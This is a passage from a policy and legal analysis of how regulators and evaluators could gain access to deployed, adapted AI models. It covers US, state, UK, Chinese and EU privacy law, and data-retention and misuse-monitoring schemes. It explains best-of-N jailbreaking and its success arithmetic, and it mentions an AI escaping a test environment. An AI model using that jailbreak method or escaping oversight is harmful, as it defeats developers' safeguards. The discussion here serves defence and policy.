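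None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that by 1 December Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bills not yet passed will lapse.

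Other proposals go further towards model access. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme that would require developers of advanced systems to take part and to supply code, training data and weights on request. By September 2026 the two were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell followed in October with a framework that envisages a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

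### Older federal powers that reach stored data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, can demand information without an AI law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots. Section 20 lets it issue a civil investigative demand for documents, electronic files and physical objects that may be relevant to a suspected unfair or deceptive practice. The agency could use both powers in its current investigation of AI developers.

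The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who has the evidence, which makes this power better suited to adapted instances than most AI legislation. Suppose the FTC suspected that an assistant's memory had caused it to mislead a bank's customers. It could demand the adapter from the cloud host, the notes from the memory company and the instruction files from the bank. It would still need the base model to run them. It is unclear whether the FTC could make the developer run the reassembled instance for investigators. A company can also contest a demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

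The FTC would have little basis for acting against the drug-discovery firm, which uses the assistant internally and deceives no consumer. A worry about chemical weapons isn't a consumer protection case. Congressional committees can subpoena records from almost anyone for a legislative purpose, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, but committees normally collect papers and testimony. Police could seize the firm's laptops with a search warrant, but they would need evidence of a crime, not just of a dangerous capability. So no federal official could require anyone to hand over the assistant simply to measure how dangerous it is.

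### State laws: mostly disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". They may redact trade secrets. As in the FRONTIER Act, a developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold. SB 53 does not give outsiders a right to test models.

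The incident duty is narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not trigger it, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one was hurt, so an escape from a test environment would probably qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly a disclosure law. NPR reported in the autumn that no law yet mandated third-party evaluations. Illinois SB 315 is a partial step toward requiring them. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, but an audit of a developer's practices need not involve testing any customer's system.

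Two California bills from 2025 dealt with certification and auditors, but neither would have required a developer or its customer to open a system to testing. SB 813 proposed private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and meet rules on independence. A register of trustworthy auditors could still help a firm that wants its assistant tested but doesn't know whom to let in.

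The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Representative Scott Peters defended uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict. Even the July text preserves state rules for companies that use AI, so Illinois could still require chemical firms to submit their assistants for testing. No state law described here imposes such a requirement, and none of the three states' AI laws lets an official demand the drug-discovery firm's instance from the firm, the host or the developer.

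### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model. Like CAISI, it gets access because developers agree to give it, though its budget is much larger than CAISI's. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. If a developer refused a test, the institute could do little more than complain to ministers.

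Britain's Information Commissioner has stronger powers but works in a different field, enforcing data protection law. The Commissioner can serve an assessment notice requiring an organisation that handles personal data to let inspectors onto its premises, show them its equipment and documents, and let them watch it process the data.

The drug-discovery firm's notes record how each chemist likes questions answered, which is personal data. The Commissioner could therefore inspect the assistant's memory at the firm and serve a notice on the memory company as well. Inspectors might even watch the assistant answer a chemist's question, but only to check compliance with data protection law. They could examine whether the notes about staff were lawful, but not test how much the assistant helps with nerve agents. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to run that test but could not insist on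 access.

### China

China comes closer to compelling access to a deployed service. Article 19 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI lets the authorities inspect generative AI services. Providers have to explain their training data and algorithms and supply the technical and data support an inspection needs. The officials involved must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The measures don't mention memory, but for a public chatbot with stored memories, "data support" could plausibly include a user's saved notes.

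Article 2 excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A drug-discovery firm's internal assistant therefore falls outside the measures, much as a research tool may fall outside the EU's AI Act. However, the 2021 Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security or a criminal investigation. These bodies could use the law to seek the adapter and the notes from the firm or from a host in China, but it doesn't establish a system of safety testing.

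### Whether the law should compel access

Supporters of mandatory outside evaluation point out that evaluators have little leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. He told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

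Publishing more information wouldn't solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so somebody independent has to see them in private. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly calls for evidence that people can verify instead of faith in institutions. CAISI's unexplained silence is a reason to want verifiable evidence from government testers too.

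The best evidence for voluntary arrangements is CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, many on models without their usual safeguards. The European Commission had apparently not yet ordered access to any model by then. Cooperation can be quick, and a company threatened with penalties may give only what its lawyers think the law requires. Legal powers to compel access also don't create more testers, and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He thinks fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, though he favours licensed verifiers over leaving the matter to the companies.

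Confidentiality is a more serious objection to testing adapted instances than to testing base models. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can sometimes extract a model's training data. If an evaluator questioned the drug-discovery firm's assistant, the answers might include private laboratory results from its adapter. The firm would bear that loss, whereas the developer would bear most of the risk in a test of the base model. A voluntary test lets the firm set conditions beforehand, and a statute would have to protect the firm at least as well.

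For base models, the case for a legal backstop is strong, because companies can end voluntary access whenever they choose, and the law wouldn't have to replace the existing agreements. For adapted instances, a duty on developers would not be enough, and the timing of audits would matter too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An evaluator who audited the developer once a year would learn very little about an instance holding eight months of a chemist's notes.

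A law covering those notes would have to place a duty on the customer and require the host and the memory company to help. It could be limited to the few firms with specialist data in dangerous fields, so most businesses would never be inspected. Until such a law exists, an evaluator who wants to test the drug-discovery firm's assistant needs permission from the firm, and the firm is more likely to agree if its data never leaves its control.

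## Privacy and confidentiality law as a limit on access

The drug-discovery firm may be willing to let an evaluator test its assistant, but its permission doesn't cover everything the assistant holds. A developer can usually give evaluators access to a base model on its own authority because most of the secrets in it are the developer's, but other people have rights over much of what is in an adapted instance. The assistant's notes may include personal data about the chemists. They may also mention that a colleague missed a week of experiments because of chemotherapy, which is health data about someone who may never have used the assistant. Some of the laboratory results may belong to a partner company that shared them in confidence. If a chemist asked about a patent dispute, the assistant may have saved a summary of the lawyers' advice.

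European law mostly allows evaluators to see a real instance with a clear legal basis and safeguards, even though nobody can consent on behalf of all these people. It blocks access outright in a few situations, including the random sampling of consumer accounts that evaluators would find most useful. American law is less settled and depends more on who is requesting access.

### When fine-tuned weights are personal data

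The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This clearly includes saved notes that mention someone. It is harder to tell whether an adapter's weights qualify, because nobody can read a name directly from them.

At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considered when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the chance that anyone could extract the data directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. Authorities have to consider every means of doing so that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.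 The Board calls for a case-by-case assessment of the rest, since personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters.

By this test, an adapter trained only on solubility measurements isn't personal data. A bank's adapter trained on customers' emails may well be, unless the bank can show that attempts to extract the emails fail. Fine-tuning often repeats a small set of examples several times, which makes memorisation more likely. White-box access also gives evaluators better means of extraction than ordinary users have, so an adapter that appears anonymous in ordinary use might not be anonymous to them.

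The recipient's position has mattered more since *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). In that case, a banking authority had given the accounting firm Deloitte comments with codes in place of the authors' names. The EU's Court of Justice held that such data aren't necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the authors. They were still personal for the authority, which had to tell the authors about possible recipients. A developer that stripped the names from users' memories before giving them to METR would be in the authority's position and would have to tell users about possible recipients too. METR might fall outside the GDPR, but it would be risky to assume so, because months of notes on someone's job, town and illnesses can identify them without a name.

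Courts have also begun to disagree, so far only in copyright cases, about whether a model's weights contain its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model's weights stored no copies of its training photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics in their weights. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but a court hearing a data protection case would probably consider similar technical evidence.

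### What the GDPR asks of an evaluator

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The drug-discovery firm is the controller of its assistant's notes. The cloud host and the memory company are processors, so neither may give an evaluator access to the notes unless the firm agrees or the law requires it. OpenAI is a controller for ChatGPT's consumer memory. An evaluator can be a processor if the firm hires it to run a test to the firm's specification, but a government institute that chooses its own questions is a controller, with all of a controller's duties.

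A controller needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. Consent works for a volunteer who obtains a copy of her own instance's memory and hands it over, as long as she understands the test and can change her mind. It works badly for employees, who may not feel free to refuse, and it doesn't cover the colleagues and relatives who appear in the memory. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for AI features in messaging apps, listing group consent among the matters that need careful thought.

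A company can rely on legal obligation if a statute orders it to give access, and the authority running the test can rely on its public task. Both grounds need a basis in EU or national law, which a voluntary agreement with a developer doesn't create. (The European Commission works under a separate regulation for EU institutions, with much the same rules.)

Private evaluators can also claim a legitimate interest, though public authorities can't when performing their official tasks. The EDPB asks whether the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, whether a less intrusive method would serve it, and whether people's rights outweigh it, given what they could reasonably expect. The second question will often decide whether the claim succeeds. Invented notes are enough to show that memory can weaken a model's refusals, so an evaluator has a decent argument for using real users' notes only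 if it wants to know how often that has happened.

Purpose limitation also restricts access. People told the assistant things to get help, so using that information in a safety test is a new purpose. The GDPR permits a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one, taking into account the link between them, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and the safeguards. It also treats properly safeguarded scientific research as compatible. Checking that an assistant still behaves safely is fairly close to the reason people use it, so a test that released only scores might be allowed. Sending a user's memories to an immigration office would not be allowed unless a specific law provided for it.

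The rules on special categories of data are the main barrier. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, and legitimate interest is not among its few exceptions. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment involving Meta, in which the Court of Justice held that one sensitive item brings a whole data set under the prohibition if the company collected everything in bulk and couldn't separate the items. A year of somebody's conversations with an assistant almost certainly includes a sensitive item. Explicit consent lifts the prohibition for data about the person who gives it. The exceptions for substantial public interest and scientific research require a law that authorises the use and protects the people concerned. The AI Act provides such an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but not for measuring dangerous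 capabilities.

Data minimisation also limits the evaluator to the data it needs. For a test on toxic compounds, it needs the notes on failed syntheses but is unlikely to need those on each chemist's preferred style of answer. However, removing notes changes the instance, and an evaluator looking for misbehaviour may not know beforehand which note causes it. A sensible compromise is to run the complete instance where it is already hosted, prevent the evaluator from browsing the notes, and release only scores and the few relevant transcripts.

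Test scores can still reveal private information. Knodel and colleagues explain that end-to-end encryption, which lets only a message's sender and recipients read it, is also meant to hide anything derived from the message, such as whether it contains a given word. The GDPR is less absolute, but a score of zero on questions about one rare disease could tell an outsider something about the patient.

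The table applies these rules to some plausible requests.

| Request | Likely result under the GDPR | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user lets an evaluator test her own assistant | Allowed, with care | Explicit consent covers her data; other people's data needs another ground |
| A firm invites an evaluator to test its internal assistant | Often allowed | The firm is the controller, but it must inform staff and have a ground for any sensitive data |
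| A developer gives a private evaluator random users' memories without asking them | Blocked in practice | Sensitive data with neither consent nor an authorising law |
| A cloud host opens a customer's account on its own initiative | Blocked | The host may act only on the customer's instructions |
| An EU authority orders access under a law written for the purpose | Allowed | The law supplies the basis, if it is proportionate and has safeguards |
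| An American agency demands European users' data | Blocked, unless an international agreement or another transfer rule allows it | A foreign order isn't enough by itself |

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI companies

The main American obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Section 2702, reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, forbids both from knowingly divulging the contents of communications to "any person or entity", which includes outside testers such as METR as well as the police. Users can consent to disclosure, and the government can compel it with legal process ranging from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data.

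Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies are providers under the Act. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. By the same reasoning, prompts and the model's replies are protected contents. She also found that a federal agent had cited the Act when applying for a warrant directed to OpenAI, though she admits he may have copied the wording from a template. A panel of lawyers described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act likely covers many chatbots.

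The Act's rules for remote computing protect material that the provider creates by processing a customer's communications. A memory that summarizes past chats fits this description fairly well, and an adapter trained on a customer's files might too.

The counter-argument is that the same rules don't protect data that the provider may access for purposes other than storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they analyse users' content for their own business. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. A developer that trains its models on consumers' chats is in a similar position to Snap, unlike a memory company that promises never to use its customers' notes. If the argument holds, the Act protects the drug-discovery firm's notes better than a private person's ChatGPT memory, which is probably not what Congress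 would have wanted.

The drug-discovery firm isn't bound by section 2702, since it offers its assistant to staff and not to the public. As the memory company's customer, it can also consent to disclosure of the notes. The Act is therefore an obstacle mainly when an evaluator tries to get the notes from the memory company without going through the customer. Similarly, a Federal Trade Commission demand for a bank's stored notes would be more likely to succeed if it were sent to the bank.

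A provider may voluntarily disclose non-content account records to anyone except a government body. If the Act applies, OpenAI could show METR how large each user's memory file is and when it last changed, but it generally couldn't volunteer the same records to CAISI.

### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

An official who wants to compel access also has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which requires searches to be reasonable. A safety inspection usually starts without a suspected crime, so the official can't get an ordinary criminal warrant.

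*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) sets a minimum for such inspections. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could be punished without first having a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The city could still use an administrative subpoena, which officers can issue themselves, as long as the owner could challenge it. The Court applies a looser rule to closely regulated industries, but it had recognised only four (liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards) and declined to add hotels. Frontier AI would have trouble qualifying without something like a licensing system.

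In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked a city law before it took effect. The law would have required booking platforms to report every month on their short-term rentals, including hosts' names, addresses and contact details. Engelmayer found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in these records, and that demanding nearly all of them, without suspicion about any particular host, was probably unreasonable. The city settled with Airbnb in 2020 for narrower reports.

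A law requiring OpenAI to send every user's memories to CAISI each month would repeat New York's mistake with far more intimate data. But an order for access to one firm's assistant, with time to object, looks more like the subpoena that *Patel* permits.

Both cases concerned the rights of businesses, but users may have rights too. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone location data from Google. The Court compared the data to emails and documents that a user reasonably views as his own, even on a company's servers. A saved memory seems similar, but the Court didn't rule on chatbots, and it left open whether the police's warrant was valid. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published the month before, had found no federal ruling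 on whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. Best Lawyers cites *United States v. Warshak* (2010) as closer authority, since the appeals court required a warrant for the contents of stored emails.

Perkins Coie's panellists warned that a user's claim could weaken if the service relies on layers of agents or outside plug-ins, because more companies can see the data. Many adapted instances work that way. National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) explains that under Justice Gorsuch's property-law approach, a company's terms of service could also help determine whether the data stay protected.

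### The order to produce 20 million conversations

A civil court has forced OpenAI to disclose more user data than any testing body is known to have received. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They proposed sampling more than 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

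The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the plaintiffs could read. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing details that identified users.

OpenAI (2025) objected that a conversation without names, contact details and numbers can still describe someone's finances, immigration status or trading strategy. The users had no part in the lawsuit and no opportunity to object. The plaintiffs estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 in this sample, were particularly relevant to their claims. OpenAI offered to use search terms to find those conversations and automatic classifiers to describe the rest.

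Wang considered the whole sample relevant because conversations that reproduced articles bore on the plaintiffs' claims and the others bore on OpenAI's defences. She accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but thought the burden on users would be minimal once OpenAI had de-identified the logs. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". He reviewed her orders for clear error, so he didn't have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter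 against reproducing protected books and articles.

The case is good evidence that users' privacy doesn't always defeat a bulk demand for data, but it is a weak precedent for evaluators because OpenAI was a defendant and the plaintiffs got old transcripts, not memories or the ability to run anyone's instance. OpenAI objected on proportionality grounds and cited no privacy statute, so its objections did little to settle whether the Stored Communications Act protects chat logs. De-identification would also suit a test badly, because an assistant may behave differently once its memory has lost its names, dates and numbers.

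### Trade secrets and professional secrecy

A user's consent does much less to permit access to secrets that belong to someone else. For example, a chemist can't release her employer's confidential results, and her employer can't release its partner's.

Trade secrets are the easier problem. In both the EU and the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has value because it is secret and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can show it to an evaluator under a duty of confidence without losing that protection, and EU law treats a disclosure as lawful if another law requires it. The danger comes after the disclosure, from a leak, a competitor's freedom-of-information request or an evaluator who takes a job with a rival. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a company's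 trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential.

NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that these risks call for vetting researchers and for limiting and monitoring their access. It also noted that researchers risk claims for breach of contract or copyright. An evaluator who tested a bank's assistant with only one employee's permission could face such a claim.

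Professional secrecy is harder to deal with because it protects clients and patients, so a lawyer or doctor can't waive it for the sake of a test. American courts have begun to decide how legal privilege applies to chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to disclose chats to third parties, including regulators, as National Law Review's *Claude Is Not an Attorney* (2026) recounts. The defendant had also acted without his lawyer's instruction. It remains open whether the result would change if a lawyer had directed the use, according to Farrell Fritz's *The Risk Of Using Generative AI* (2026).

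The case for protection is much stronger when the assistant is a law firm's own and a contract keeps its data confidential. Its memory may summarise advice to hundreds of clients, each of whom holds the privilege. If the firm let an evaluator read that memory, a client's opponent could argue that the privilege had been waived. Most American courts don't accept that someone can waive privilege for a government agency and keep it against everyone else.

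The GDPR lets EU member states restrict even data protection authorities' access to material under professional secrecy, so an AI testing body shouldn't expect broader access. Using invented clients and patients is probably the only practical way to test most law firms' and hospitals' systems under current law.

### What a lawful access statute would have to contain

A statute could remove many of these obstacles if it were much more specific than the AI laws now in force. It would have to place duties on the customer, the host and the memory company, and name the testing authority, the purpose of the tests and the conditions that trigger an order. The company could then rely on a legal obligation, and the authority on a public task, as grounds for processing data under the GDPR. The statute would also avoid the indiscriminate collection that defeated New York's law.

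For sensitive data, the statute would need an express authorisation and matching safeguards. The authority should have to explain why invented or volunteered notes won't answer its question. It should test the instance in place where possible, take away only the results it needs and delete any copies. An American version would also need an exception to the Stored Communications Act and would have to let the holder contest an order before any penalty. After *Chatrie*, a subpoena may not be enough for a private person's memories, so an administrative warrant would be safer. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), judges have been able to issue these warrants without evidence of a crime, for inspections that follow reasonable standards.

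Access rules should protect trade secrets by penalizing leaks, exempting the secrets from freedom-of-information requests and limiting evaluators' work for competitors. Evaluators who follow the rules should be immune from contract and copyright claims. An independent reviewer should remove privileged material before testing, and a statutory clause should preserve the privilege if some gets through. Congress has already passed such a clause for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against others.

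The hardest clause to write would govern other uses of the results. Users would have good reason to fear a safety test that could also be used to gather evidence against them, so an access statute should keep evaluators' copies from the police, tax and immigration officials, and people suing the user. But a complete ban would be hard to defend if an evaluator came across a chemist's plan to poison a water supply. The Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose the contents of communications in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and the access statute could copy that exception. If it allowed much broader disclosure, courts might treat the inspection as a criminal search and require an ordinary warrant.

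## Zero data retention and customer-held keys

Even a well-drafted access statute can only make a company hand over what it holds or can get. Developers and cloud hosts hold little of some business customers' data because banks, hospitals and law firms insist on this. Regulators can face three barriers: a promise not to keep data, a technical separation between customers, and encryption that the company storing the data can't undo.

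Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. The developer's machines still process the full text to answer, so the developer could keep a copy but promises not to. Tenant isolation is the separation between customers' accounts on a cloud host. On some hosts, the model's developer is also not allowed to access those accounts and has no practical means of doing so without the host's help. Customer-held keys are encryption keys that only the customer controls, so a developer that stores the encrypted data cannot read it.

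| Barrier | Developer's position | Order to hand over existing data | Order to change future practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | Will not keep the data | Yields nothing, apart from exceptions to the promise | Could make the developer start keeping records, if the law allows it |
| Tenant isolation | May not enter the customer's account | Yields nothing, because the host has the data | Could make the developer ask the host, which may refuse |
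| Customer-held keys | Cannot read what it stores | Yields files that nobody can read without the customer | Could make the developer redesign its service, but old files stay locked |

In May 2025, the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve, from then on, chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with ZDR, so the case did not establish whether a court can override a promise not to retain data.

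Encryption with customer-held keys normally protects data only in storage. A language model needs readable text, so a machine must decrypt the prompt before the model can answer it. In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was in early testing of "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing.

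### What ZDR leaves out

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible API customers, except that it keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so it doesn't protect the ChatGPT memory of people on those plans.

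ZDR also can't cover data that must persist between requests. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, lists several exceptions in documentation it last checked on 10 November 2026. Anthropic's Files API doesn't qualify for ZDR because Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Some OpenAI services may still store limited "application state", even though ZDR switches off the setting that saves responses. Output files from batch jobs, which process many requests in the background, last 29 to 30 days.

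Anthropic's newer privacy arrangement for business customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, has similar gaps. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the arrangement covers requests through the Messages API, the ordinary way of sending Claude a prompt, but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or Claude Managed Agents sessions.

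Where an assistant's memory is stored determines whether the developer has anything to hand over. Notes written with Anthropic's memory tool stay with the customer, so under zero data retention (ZDR) Anthropic keeps no copy. If the same customer uploads the notes as files, Anthropic holds them until the customer deletes them. Fine-tuned weights can't fall under ZDR, because the customer would have no model left after the first request, so isolation and encryption keys have to protect them instead.

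A promise of zero data retention also binds only the company that makes it. A DigitalOcean customer can switch on Signals, a feature that records users' prompts, calls to tools and databases, retrieved documents and intermediate steps. A firm can therefore have zero data retention from a developer and still have a detailed history of its assistant stored elsewhere. An evaluator who wants that history should ask the firm.

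### What the developer sees on a cloud host

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's cloud also isolate customers' fine-tuned models from the original developer. An order to OpenAI for a bank's fine-tuned model on Microsoft's cloud would therefore achieve little, while an order to Microsoft could at least reach the company that stores it. Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so isolation keeps its customers apart from one another but can't separate the developer from the host.

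If the customer has encrypted the fine-tuned weights with its own key, the host can't read the stored file without that key. But the host's software has to use the key to load the model, and the weights are normally readable in memory while the model runs. An order to the host might therefore give access to a running model even when it couldn't give access to the stored one, though the host would probably resist such an order.

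A regulator can't always tell who has the data from the name of the cloud company. DigitalOcean runs some models entirely on its own machines and sends nothing back to their creators, but it forwards requests for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to those companies. Amazon sells Claude in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data retained through Bedrock stays with Amazon, while Anthropic handles the data retained through Claude Platform on AWS. A regulator who knows only that a bank uses Claude on Amazon would therefore still have to find out which service the bank bought. Anthropic says that data retained through Google's platform stays with Google, but it doesn't say the same about Microsoft's.

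### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, which it called "Covered Models", beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic or the cloud host would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Terms for other Claude models did not change. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

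Anthropic's argument was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. If each variation succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5%, an attacker who makes *N* = 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request alone may flag none of them, but 500 near-copies in a row are easy to recognise. An attacker who sends ten a day needs 50 days, and a 30-day record would contain 300 of them. At one a day, the record would contain only 30, but the attack would take more than 16 months. Retention therefore makes this attack slower or easier to spot, but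 the arithmetic doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never claimed it did.

Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff could not read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. The developer had the data and could read it, but only in the circumstances its own rules allowed.

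Many customers could not accept even that, because bringing in another company to hold their data meant notifying their own clients, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits. Some also have rules that limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers weren't cleared for that work. One practical result is that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, listed Fable 5 on its *Extended AI Features* page as an optional model without ZDR, subject to human review and not compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

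Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule, but called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August. It accepted that serious misuse can emerge over several interactions, but said it could look for patterns without giving its staff access to the content. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

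In Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. In either case, OpenAI's automated systems search related conversations together for risks. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can then check its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI anything in an appeal.

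OpenAI could therefore cut off a customer without reading any of the conversation that triggered the alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives. OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September, but doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

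On 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar system. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. These customers are a self-selected group of large buyers, as Help Net Security observes, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller firms want.

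Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys and access rules. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the system's release to enterprise customers as a public beta on 23 November. "Softens" is fair because, according to Metz, customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage instead of Anthropic's.

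Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that a case includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. A case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

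Anthropic emphasised in its September announcement that flags go directly to the customer. Turow added in November that Anthropic gets an alert too, though it can't open the related data. That is close to what OpenAI receives under its system.

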